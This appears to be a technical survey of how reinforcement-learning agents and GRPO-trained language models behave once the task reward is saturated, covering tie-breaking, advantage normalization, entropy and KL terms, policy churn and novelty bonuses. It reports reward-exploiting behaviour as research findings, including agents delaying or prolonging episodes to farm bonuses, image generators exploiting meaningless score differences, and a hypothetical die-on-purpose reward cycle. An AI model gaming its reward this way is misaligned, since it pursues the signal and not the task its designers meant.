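# How goal-directed agents behave when the task reward is saturated

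## What a saturated task reward leaves undecided

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers use the reward to specify a task, for example by giving a point for each can a robot picks up or for winning a game. The reward is saturated when further or different effort can no longer raise it. This happens when the program already collects every point available, or does so with so little effort that most of its time is left over. The program keeps choosing actions, but the task no longer determines which ones. Something else must explain its choices, perhaps noise from the learning process, a bonus for novelty, or habits formed during training.

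### Agents, policies and returns

Sutton and Barto (2018) define the basic terms in the chapter "Finite Markov Decision Processes" of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and observes the new state. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will choose each action in each state.

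What the agent maximises is the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Where the interaction breaks up into separate runs, such as games or trips through a maze, each run is an episode and a plain sum will do. A task that never ends needs something else, because the plain sum can be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to its delay:

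G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100. The value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

A finite problem always has at least one optimal policy and often has many. In the small grid that Sutton and Barto solve as an example, several squares have more than one best move, and any policy that chooses only among best moves is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same result for a much wider class of environments, and uses the term "argmax tie" for two actions that share the maximal value. An agent may take either action or choose between them at random. The theory of optimal behaviour identifies a set of best policies but gives no reason to expect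 one over another.

### Task reward and intrinsic reward

The task reward, or extrinsic reward, is the reward a designer attaches to the task. An intrinsic reward is one the agent itself computes from its experience or internal state, such as a bonus for being surprised. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, class hunger as internal but extrinsic, because the signal arises in the body but the agent acts on it to get food. They count a motivation as intrinsic only if it depends on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what those pieces mean. The wider usage, which counts hunger as intrinsic, is more convenient for studying saturation, because an internal need is one of the things that can guide behavior once the task reward no longer does.

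Most systems that use both kinds of reward simply add them:

r = r_task + β·r_int

Here β, the bonus coefficient, sets the weight of the intrinsic part. Either part can be zero. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, point out that the policy which maximises this sum need not maximise the task reward. They therefore add a constraint that lets the bonus choose only among policies that already earn the maximum task return. This constraint formally describes tie-breaking, but it is hard to apply because in many practical problems nobody knows the maximum. Chen and colleagues had to approximate it.

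### Ceilings, ties and needs already met

The word "saturated" can cover three different situations, and they license different predictions.

A return is at its ceiling when no policy could earn more. Reaching the ceiling does not by itself give the agent any freedom in how it acts. In the textbook task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, for example, the agent earns one point for every step on which the pole stays up. An agent that never drops the pole earns the maximum, but one careless push would lose it all later points, so it has to keep balancing the pole to stay at the ceiling.

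An agent also can't easily tell whether it has reached the maximum reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) describes agents trained to cross a grid along an invisible path, which they could find only by stepping off it and losing their position. Success earned a reward of 1. Adding a penalty of 1/128 for each false step didn't change the best policy, because an agent that knows the path makes no false steps. But with the penalty, all six network designs ended with a success rate of zero. The agents spent all 128 steps of the episode moving more or less at random among squares they had found to be safe. Their return of 0 was far below the maximum, but exploring further to raise it meant risking penalties.

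A tie is a set of policies that earn the same return, and it can occur well below the ceiling. The clearest real cases come from Go. Programs of the AlphaGo family learn from a reward that records only who won. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, note that AlphaGo plays suboptimal moves in final positions because it gets the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by thirty. *SAI* (2019), which describes a related program, extends the observation to lost positions, noting that the estimated chance of winning separates good moves from bad ones as poorly when it is very low as when it is very high.

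Designers can add a second criterion. KataGo, the program behind *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), adds to the win-or-lose reward a smaller term that rises with the margin of victory. This term flattens out far from the margin the program expects, so the program has a reason to take a few likely extra points but not to gamble for thirty. Pasqualini and colleagues instead trained a program on the margin alone, on a small 9×9 board. It lost fourteen of fifteen games to a strong amateur. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried for a bigger lead when a narrow win was available, and lost. A saturated reward leaves the choice among winning moves undecided, but it also gives a program no reason to risk a won game for a larger margin.

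Whether policies tie also depends on how the designer adds up the rewards. Researchers often model an episodic task as an endless one in which the agent receives zero for ever after it finishes. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that every policy then ties at zero if the criterion is the average reward per step. Discounting restores the differences. Intrinsic rewards have the same weakness. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses an agent that must choose at the start between an inspection, which reveals whether an alarm will ever ring, and a display of random digits that it can play with. The agent receives a bonus that shrinks each time an observation recurs. Under every policy, this bonus has an infinite sum and a long-run average of zero, so neither criterion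 separates the policies. Over any fixed period of 64 steps or more, however, the total bonus does differ between policies, and every policy that maximises it skips the inspection.

When a need has been met, the reward itself comes and goes, so food rewards an agent only when it is hungry. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, proposes using this timing to tell motivations apart. Hunger fades when the agent has eaten and returns when its reserves fall, whereas the urge to acquire a particular piece of knowledge disappears permanently once the agent has it, unless the agent forgets. A full agent's actions can still differ in value because it may get hungry again. If it will be hungry in 50 steps, then at γ = 0.99 a meal worth 1 at that time is already worth about 0.6, and wandering out of reach of food lowers the agent's expected return now. The task reward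 leaves a full agent's choice of action undecided only if the agent does not look ahead or always has food at hand.

### An exit worth one point

Sutton and Barto pose a puzzle about a robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After much training, the robot escapes no faster than before, because it receives the same total reward whether it wanders for an hour or walks straight out.

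Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching an exit within 100 steps, and the shortest path takes 10. The episode ends at the exit or at step 100. Without discounting, every policy that reaches the exit in time gets the same reward, so the task reward doesn't determine what the agent does with the other 90 steps. If the agent also gets an intrinsic reward for, say, standing in a room with a view, any positive amount, even a millionth of a point, is enough to determine how a perfect maximiser uses those steps, because it can collect the intrinsic reward without losing any task reward.

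A larger per-step reward for the view can outweigh the task reward as well as break ties. If the room is at the starting point, 10 steps from the exit, the agent has to leave at step 90 and give up 10 of these per-step rewards to collect 1 point. It will do so as long as each is below 0.1. Above 0.1, it never leaves the room.

Discounting breaks the tie between early and late exits. With γ = 0.99, an exit on the tenth step is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, and an exit on the hundredth is worth about 0.37. Routes of equal length are still worth the same. If the exit lies five squares east and five squares north across open floor, the agent can choose among 252 shortest routes.

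Put the agent one step from the exit and offer it a payment w for each step that it waits. Leaving at once earns 1. Waiting one step and then leaving earns w + 0.99. Waiting is therefore better whenever w is more than 0.01, which is 1 − γ. For a wait of n steps the comparison is

w(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ > 1

and this reduces to the same condition, w > 1 − γ, whatever n may be. The agent's behaviour consequently has no middle range. At 0.009 a step it walks out immediately. At 0.011 it waits until the last step before the deadline.

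An added reward can encourage an agent to put off finishing a task even if it favours no particular place or activity. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward raises the value of all states equally and changes no decisions. But if the agent can end the episode, a positive constant gives it extra reward for every step it continues.

The threshold describes the best policy, and agents in training may depart from it. Malegaonkar and colleagues used the same criterion to design a distraction for their invisible-path task. They gave agents a reward of about 0.0008 per step for re-entering squares they already knew, with γ = 0.995. This was less than a sixth of the reward needed to make staying away from the goal the best policy. Success rates among the five designs with a memory still fell from 14–20 per cent to 2–7 per cent. A plausible reason is that these agents seldom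 reached the goal even without the distraction, so they had little experience of its large reward, while they received the small one constantly.

### Agents that never had a task

Many of the experiments on what agents do with spare steps use no task reward at all. When policies tie on task return, the intrinsic reward alone determines their ranking, so an experimenter can set r_task to zero and study the intrinsic reward's effect in isolation. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, did this in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with agents whose only reward was the error in their own predictions of what would happen next.

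Burda and colleagues found that deleting the score does not fully remove the task, because the signal marking the end of an episode still reveals much of it. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, giving an agent a fixed point for every step it stays alive is enough to produce a high score, even though the point only rewards it for not finishing. After they removed the end-of-episode signal, one version of their curiosity-driven agent still outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, though in a few games the curious agents did worse. They suggest that game designers lay out their worlds so that whatever is interesting also tends to score. Results of this kind reflect the design of the environment as well as the agent's curiosity.

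The behavior of an agent with no task is an imperfect guide to the behavior of an agent that has finished its task. An agent that has finished its task chooses only among policies that keep its return, so it must still be at the exit by step 100, while an agent with no task can ignore the exit. The two agents may also reach different states. If a game-playing agent collects its points and then starts playing with skulls, it has reached those skulls using skills it learned partly by pursuing points, and an agent without a score might never reach them.

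An agent's history also matters, because training on a task leaves it with a policy and value estimates shaped by that task, and its usual route is no longer new to it. Something comparable happens in animals. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, a review, recounts the psychologist Harry Harlow's observation that rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for no reward, and that monkeys rewarded for doing so explored less of their own accord than monkeys that had never been rewarded. The mechanism may have no counterpart in software, but the observation is a reason not to ignore an agent's past rewards. Robotics experiments seldom test the effect of past rewards, because free exploration tends to come before the task. In a competition Baldassarre describes, a simulated robot first plays freely with objects and only afterwards receives tasks. That order shows what free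 play contributes to later work, but reveals little about what an agent does when the work is over. Experiments that leave language models running with no task may have the same limitation.

Several things might decide how an agent uses its spare steps. The first is the learning algorithm, whose noise and defaults can shift the agent between equally rewarded policies even when nobody has added a bonus. The second is the rewards that designers add on purpose, such as those for novelty, learning progress, empowerment (a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future) and needs that an agent can satisfy. The third is unintended drives instilled by training, and the fourth is the habits of language models. Finally, an agent with full reward may keep acting in order to protect it.

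## What the learning algorithm does when every outcome scores the same

When every course of action earns the same return and there is no added bonus, the update rule determines whether the policy of an agent in training stays the same, moves steadily in one direction or wanders.

### Equal returns and zero advantage

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network whose weights fix the probability π(y|x) of giving answer y to prompt x. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which trains language models this way, writes the direction of the update as

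∇J = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

Here J is the expected reward, E is an average over sampled answers, and ∇log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that makes answer y more likely. The rule makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward.

If every answer earns the same reward c, the average update is c·Σ π ∇log π, which equals c·∇Σπ. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and so is the average update.

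When every answer earns the same reward, the updates cancel only on average. If an agent samples one answer and receives 1 point, the update makes that answer more likely, whichever it was. Designers reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the average reward. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better an answer did than average. With equal rewards and an exact baseline, every advantage is zero and the task adds nothing to the update. If a second network estimates the baseline, its errors still leave some noise.

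Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models on problems with checkable answers, takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant, gives the formula:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

For example, eight answers might each score 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If all eight are correct, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting these advantages to zero.

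If seven of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, as much weight as the other seven together. The total update is still smaller than for an evenly split group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update's size is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G when k of G answers are correct. For a group of eight, this factor is 0.5 with four correct answers, 0.33 with seven and zero with eight.

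*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains models with random rewards, using a coin flip for each answer. These rewards carry no more information about the answers than a constant reward does, but the chance that all the flips in a group of eight match is only 2 in 256, so nearly every group changes the policy.

### How often groups are unanimous

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous (all right or all wrong) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) notes. For groups of eight, that probability is 66 per cent when p is 95 per cent, and 92 per cent when p is 99 per cent.

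Groups in which every outcome scores the same take up a growing share of training as models improve. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of zero advantages rose from about 40 to 69 per cent while a 7-billion-parameter model trained, and that accuracy levelled off over the same period.

Such figures include failures as well as successes, because a group of eight wrong answers also ties. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 800 groups of four answers to school mathematics problems. All four answers scored the same in 69 per cent of the groups, but all four were correct in only 14.5 per cent. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) counts saturation more directly, using 128 answers from a small reasoning model to each of 7,500 problems. The model never failed on 2,455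 of the problems, and it failed between one and seven times on another 2,147.

Safety training can run into the same problem. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the model learned nothing from GRPO on 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000, probably because it often refused a harmful request in all eight of its responses and earned full reward for each. The experimenters did not record how often all eight responses scored the same, so this is an inference.

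### A thousandth of a point

When the reward includes a second, much smaller term, dividing by the standard deviation lets that term determine all the advantages once every answer is correct. Suppose all eight answers are correct and a length penalty takes 0.001 from the longest. The rewards are seven 1s and one 0.999. The standard deviation shrinks along with the differences, so the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65, and the update treats the long answer exactly as it would have treated a wrong one. In a group that does contain a wrong answer, the same penalty would shift an advantage by only about 0.003, so the length term has almost no influence until the model masters the prompt.

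*APR* (2026) derives the general case, in which each correct answer earns 1 − βL, where L measures its excess length. In an all-correct group, subtracting the mean removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation removes β. Halving β to make the penalty gentler therefore changes nothing in these groups. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator, but this lets β matter only if the constant is large compared with the spread of the rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, only the sign of the difference between the rewards remains.

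Learning from such a small tie-breaker would ordinarily be slow. Normalization speeds it up, but also speeds up learning from noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) used a learned reward model, whose scores are noisy and often close together, and found that removing the division step from normalization improved both the quality and the variety of the text. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes image generators that learned to exploit meaningless differences between nearly identical scores.

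The damage can be severe, though it isn't inevitable. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains models to recommend items, one vote out of 40 could produce the same advantage as a unanimous choice. One run diverged after about 850 steps, but another model, trained with a control on length, did not. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a reward difference of 0.001 stays at 0.001, but the length term can still influence training. With 15 of 16 answers correct, a correct answer starts only 0.0625 above the mean, so its advantage becomes negative if its length penalty exceeds the group's average penalty by more than that. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) adjusts the penalty's strength to keep the advantage positive for correct answers of average length. Normalization also affects farming, in which an agent repeats a cycle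 of events because each repetition earns reward.

### Entropy bonuses and reference models

Many training objectives include terms that don't depend on the task reward, and these still affect the policy when the advantages are zero. One example is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy. With a bonus of weight λ, the best policy for a single choice gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, so it makes answers with equal rewards equally likely.

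Over many steps, maximizing entropy can differ from choosing evenly at each step. In the earlier example, an agent could reach an exit five squares east and five north by 252 shortest routes. If it keeps to those routes, the policy with the most entropy takes each with probability 1/252. Tossing a fair coin at every square where both directions are open would instead produce the route straight east and then straight north once in 32 trips on average. Because an entropy bonus is added on every step, it can also reward delay. With four moves to choose from and λ = 0.01, a fully random choice adds about 0.014 to the reward, more than the 0.01 per step at which waiting beat leaving when γ was 0.99.

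A second common term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/λ), where π_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model and r is its reward. If algebra and geometry both always solve a problem, and the reference model uses algebra three times as often, the trained model will keep that ratio.

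*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sampled 512 answers per problem from a small mathematics model and examined the problems on which every answer received the same reward. On these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update.

Without such terms, variety can disappear even though the task never penalises it. *DAPO* drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. In its first runs, entropy fell quickly and some groups contained nearly identical answers. The paper attributes this to a limit that lets the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) grow by at most 20 per cent relative to the policy that sampled it. Under this limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Raising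 the limit to 28 per cent kept entropy higher.

### Policy churn

Neural networks share weights across situations, so an update based on one state also changes the agent's behaviour in others. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in agents that estimate the value of each action and usually take the highest-valued one. Across 15 Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 9 per cent of states for one agent and 6 per cent for another. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10 per cent of states, the median guess was 1,000. In Pong, where the agent's play had stopped improving and was arguably optimal, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 per cent of states.

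Ties help explain how an agent can change so much without playing worse. Schaul and colleagues also used Catch, a game in which a paddle must meet a falling ball. The game is small enough that they could compute every action's true value. Long after the agents had mastered it, most changes in their preferred moves occurred while the ball was high and the exact move mattered little. Where only one move would catch the ball, their preferences changed less and less often.

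On Atari, most switches were not between buttons with the same effect. Even when the experimenters gave an agent three copies of every action, it did not mainly swap one copy for another. But this test doesn't cover actions that are equally good only some of the time. In Pong, for example, moving up and moving down may be equally good while the ball is far away. Ties can make churn harmless, but they don't seem to be its main cause.

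Schaul and colleagues attribute churn to noisy updates acting on a shared network. Churn persisted when they fixed the data the agent learned from, and dropped sharply when they replaced deep learning with a linear model. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as unexpected changes in the network's outputs for states outside the update batch. When two actions have nearly equal estimated values, a small error can reverse their order, and a method that widened those gaps reduced churn.

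Churn varies an agent's behavior without giving it a consistent aim, but it can still help the agent learn. Agents that never took a deliberately random action learned well in many of the games, apparently because their preferences changed often. When the experimenters also made them act on an old copy of the network, which removed most of the churn, performance often collapsed.

These rates may not apply to language models, which choose tokens by probability instead of always taking the one with the highest estimated value. Schaul and colleagues suggest that such policies might change more smoothly, though their one preliminary test showed signs of high churn in some of them. But language models share weights across prompts, so training on a hard problem can change how a model answers an easy one.

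### What trainers do with saturated prompts

The simplest response is to discard groups in which every answer scores the same. The dynamic sampling method in *DAPO* keeps drawing prompts until it fills a batch with groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. Adding it to the other changes raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 42 to 50 per cent. Because the filter checks only correctness, it also removes all-correct groups in which a length term would create differences in reward.

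Filtering out prompts whose answers all score the same means generating more answers. For a prompt with success rate p, a trainer needs on average 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers to get at least one success and one failure, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). That is three answers at p = 0.5, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Training *Confucius3-Math* (2025) required generating up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. *LEEPS* (2026) tries to avoid this by predicting, before generating any answers, which prompts will produce both successes and failures.

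Dynamic sampling doesn't always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the runs with dynamic sampling did worse than those without it. Discarding a prompt also doesn't preserve the model's behaviour on it, because updates from other prompts can still change that behaviour.

Other researchers try to learn from the tied groups. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, reward every answer in an all-correct group and penalise every answer in an all-wrong one, scaling the amount for each token by how uncertain the model was there. Their best gain over GRPO was 8.61 points of accuracy. When they removed parts of the method from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three benchmarks changed as follows:

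| Training method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.79 |
| Full method | 49.90 |
| Without all-correct groups | 47.25 |
| Without all-wrong groups | 47.75 |
| Without scaling by uncertainty | 46.88 |

Without the scaling, rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones in tied groups achieved almost nothing. The scaling creates a new preference among correct answers by giving more reward to those with uncertain steps. That may be one reason the small model's answers grew much longer than under GRPO. The gains also depend on the setting. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added the method to a different training pipeline, which already replayed earlier prompts, and measured improvements of only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

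Nie and colleagues got a far larger effect from flat rewards. They replaced the group average with a fixed baseline, so a correct answer always counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1. With groups of four, accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8 per cent, against 28.4 for the normalized group average. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, at 85.8 per cent against 81.7. Nearly four-fifths of the tied groups they logged contained only wrong answers, so most of the benefit probably came from failures and is weak evidence about saturation.

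Kim and colleagues made saturated problems harder by starting the model from its own mistakes. They took a rare wrong answer to each problem, cut it off partway and had the model continue from there, choosing the cut so that the model recovered about half the time. Ordinary training on the saturated problems raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 40.7 per cent. Training from the partial wrong answers raised it to 44.5 per cent, slightly more than the 44.0 per cent from training on the same number of new problems of medium difficulty. The models became better at recovering from mistakes, but also somewhat more likely to abandon a correct start. These results suggest that a model can still learn from its rare failures on problems that look saturated.

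Another option is to give language models a curiosity bonus. *CDE* (2025) rewards answers to which the model assigned low probability, and caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward. If a wrong answer earns 0, its cap is also 0, so the bonus can only separate correct answers from one another. If GRPO then normalizes the total reward, however, the division enlarges even a capped bonus in an all-correct group, just as it enlarges a length penalty. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) avoids this by adding its exploration bonus after computing the advantages. Bonuses designed for game-playing agents are harder to transfer to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes that counting visits does not suit such a large space of possible answers, and that prediction-based bonuses require training extra networks, so it measures novelty from the language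 model's internal representations instead.

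## Novelty bonuses after the score stops rising

Designers usually add a novelty bonus to help an agent find rewards that random play would rarely reach, but the agent can still earn the bonus after it has found them. Since even a tiny bonus can break a tie between actions with equal task reward, the agent's later behaviour depends on how fast the bonus fades and where it fades last.

### Counting visits

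The simplest novelty bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a state:

r_int(s) = 1/√N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far in training. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Some designers use 1/N(s) instead, which falls faster.

Because the bonus fades with repeated visits, it eventually stops distracting the agent from the task. In the earlier example of an agent one step from an exit, with γ = 0.99, waiting was better than leaving whenever a step of waiting earned more than 0.01. If β is 0.1, the bonus exceeds that amount for the first 99 visits to the waiting place, or for the first nine under the faster formula. After that, the agent does best to leave at once. The counts carry over between episodes, so a distraction that lowers the agent's score early in training no longer does so later.

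When options are tied, though, even a faded bonus can still decide which one the agent takes. Suppose two corridors lead to the exit in the same number of steps, and the agent has used one 400 times and the other 100 times. The bonus for the less familiar corridor is twice as large, and the ratio would be the same at 40,000 and 10,000 visits. A perfect maximiser would keep taking that corridor until the counts were level. Count bonuses therefore push an agent to spread its visits evenly across tied routes, until the differences between the bonuses are too small to distinguish from the noise of learning.

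Exact counts are useless in a video game, where almost every screen differs from every other in some detail. One remedy is a pseudo-count, which designers calculate from a model that assigns each observation a probability. If the probability of an observation is ρ before the agent sees it and would be ρ′ after one more sighting, the pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Viteri and colleagues use a model with four possible observations that starts as if it had seen each of them once. When one of them appears for the first time, its probability rises from 1/4 to 2/5, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of 0.25 × 0.6/0.15 = 1. In this model, the pseudo-count always equals the true count plus one. With a model of game screens, a screen the agent has never seen can have a high pseudo-count because it resembles familiar ones.

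### Rewarding errors in prediction

A prediction-error bonus replaces the count with the error of a model that the agent trains on its own experience. In the large-scale curiosity study by Burda and colleagues, a network φ turns each screen into a list of numbers, its features. A forward model f takes the features of the current screen and the chosen action, and predicts the features of the next screen. The agent receives the squared error:

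r_int = ‖f(φ(s_t), a_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

The forward model trains on the same transitions, so its errors shrink for events that the agent has seen often.

The features determine what counts as surprising. When the forward model had to predict raw pixels, the agents did badly in every environment where the researchers tried it, probably because irrelevant details dominated the error. Inverse-dynamics features did better. They come from a network trained to predict which action the agent took between two successive screens, so it learns to keep whatever the agent can affect and drop the rest. Random features, which come from a network whose weights stay fixed at their random initial values, worked surprisingly well.

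This kind of bonus fades only when the agent can learn to predict what it observes. An agent watching television static would keep receiving it indefinitely, because static is unpredictable. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best one.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the forecast. Their method, known as RND, uses two networks that both look at the same screen. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor f̂ trains to reproduce the target's output, and the bonus is its remaining error:

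r_int = ‖f̂(s_{t+1}) − f(s_{t+1})‖²

The correct answer depends only on the screen, so a chance event in the game does not by itself keep the error high. The error is high on unfamiliar screens because the predictor has trained on few similar examples.

The researchers demonstrated this fading on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit, then tested it on new images of that digit. Its error was lower when it had trained on more examples of that digit. They also took this as evidence that ordinary training would not produce a predictor that matches the target even on inputs unlike any it has seen.

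In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the predictor can extrapolate the target to unfamiliar inputs, which makes the novelty score collapse there. They replaced the random network with a target built from random waves with adjustable bandwidth. This improved novelty detection and the agents' performance on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. An agent whose RND bonus has faded may therefore have lost its incentive to visit places it has never been.

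### Separate values for points and novelty

An agent with two rewards can estimate their future totals separately. The return is a sum, so it splits into a task part and an intrinsic part, and so does the value function:

V = V_E + V_I

V_E predicts future points and V_I predicts future novelty, which is why *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) interprets RND as a simple form of optimistic value learning. The agent can head for a distant place because earlier visits there led to novelty, even if the first steps towards it are familiar.

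Estimating future points and future novelty separately also allows them to be discounted and cut off differently. In their main experiments, Burda and colleagues discounted points at 0.999 per step and novelty at 0.99, which gives horizons of roughly 1,000 and 100 steps. They cut off the points return at "game over" but let the novelty return continue into the next game. In their example, a player attempts a risky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If the player dies, they have to replay familiar parts of the game but can still make discoveries later. Burda and colleagues did not let the points return continue across games, because an agent could then collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat the cycle.

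At each update, the algorithm calculates one advantage for points and one for novelty, then adds them with weights of 2 and 1. If the agent expects the same score whatever it does next, the points advantage is close to zero, so novelty determines the direction of the update.

Normalization partly determines how fast that influence fades. The researchers divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary. That estimate falls as the prediction errors fall, so the bonus the agent receives should shrink more slowly than the raw error.

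### Skulls, laser gates and disappearing bridges

The best-known description of an agent that has a novelty bonus but can't reach any more points comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player explores a temple of connected rooms, collecting keys and treasure while avoiding skulls, lasers and falls. Agents trained with a novelty bonus called random network distillation (RND) reached a mean score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

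Burda and colleagues noticed that an agent often collected all the points it could reliably get, by its own estimate V_E, and then settled into interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off bridges that periodically disappear. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another game full of hazards. They suggested that dangerous states may be rarer than safe ones in the agent's past experience because they are hard to reach. The predictor would then have trained on few examples of them, so its error there would stay high.

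This was a qualitative observation. The researchers said only that agents did this "frequently", and did not report how many agents did it, how much time they spent on it, or whether agents trained without the bonus ever did it.

The bonus recorded during one episode fits their explanation. The episode was the first in which the agent picked up a torch, after passing through 17 rooms. Of the spikes the researchers labelled, eight coincided with narrow escapes from enemies and four with losing a life. Others came when the agent passed a difficult obstacle or picked up an object. Danger was thus a common source of novelty in that episode, though the agent had not yet run out of points to collect.

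The two value estimates may also have given the agent less reason to avoid danger. When V_E is near zero, a game over forfeits almost no expected points, and it does not forfeit the novelty return, which continues into the next game. An agent with many points still to earn would risk more by making the same jump. This would help explain why the behaviour appeared after the scoring had finished, but it is an inference from the design, and the researchers did not test it.

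Rarity alone doesn't easily explain why an agent would settle into such a pattern. Each jump over the skull gives the predictor another example, so the bonus should decline and the agent should move on. The behaviour could last if the skull's many positions take a long time to learn, or if the predictor learns slowly. Nobody recorded the bonus during the jumping, so it isn't clear whether the behaviour would have lasted.

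The agents had not reached the maximum possible score either. The last room of the first level is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate points for opening them. The novelty bonus was too small to make up for those points, and the agents rarely found the strategy. They were playing with skulls when higher scores were still possible because they had no reliable way to reach those scores.

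### Playing without a score

The curiosity study's 54 environments give clearer evidence of what a novelty bonus produces when no points compete with it. Besides the Atari games, they included Super Mario Bros., simulated robots, mazes and a two-player version of Pong. Agents with random features outscored random play in 70 per cent of the Atari games, compared with the 75 per cent already mentioned for agents with inverse-dynamics features. Over most of training, the two figures were about 71 and 67 per cent. Random play is a weak baseline, and the score is only a proxy for how well an agent explores.

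Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal, so losing a game had no special penalty. The agents learned to avoid losing anyway, because it returned them to the opening screen, which they had seen so often that the forward model predicted it well and the bonus was small. In Breakout, the bricks that remain after many hits form complicated patterns, which are harder to predict than the full, uniform wall that returns after a loss.

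The same incentive can produce both this behavior and jumping over skulls. A curious agent has reason to stay alive if death leads somewhere familiar, but it also has reason to approach dangers that are unfamiliar. Whether it looks cautious or reckless depends on what it has already learned to predict, so a general label such as "risk-seeking" is a poor guide to how it will behave in a new game.

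In Pong, the curious agents' games grew longer while their scores levelled off. The researchers concluded that the agents were maximising the number of times the ball bounced rather than their points. OpenAI adds in its own account of the work that the agent tried to prolong the game even against the built-in opponent. When one agent controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the emulator broke down, cycling through background colours and no longer responding to the controls.

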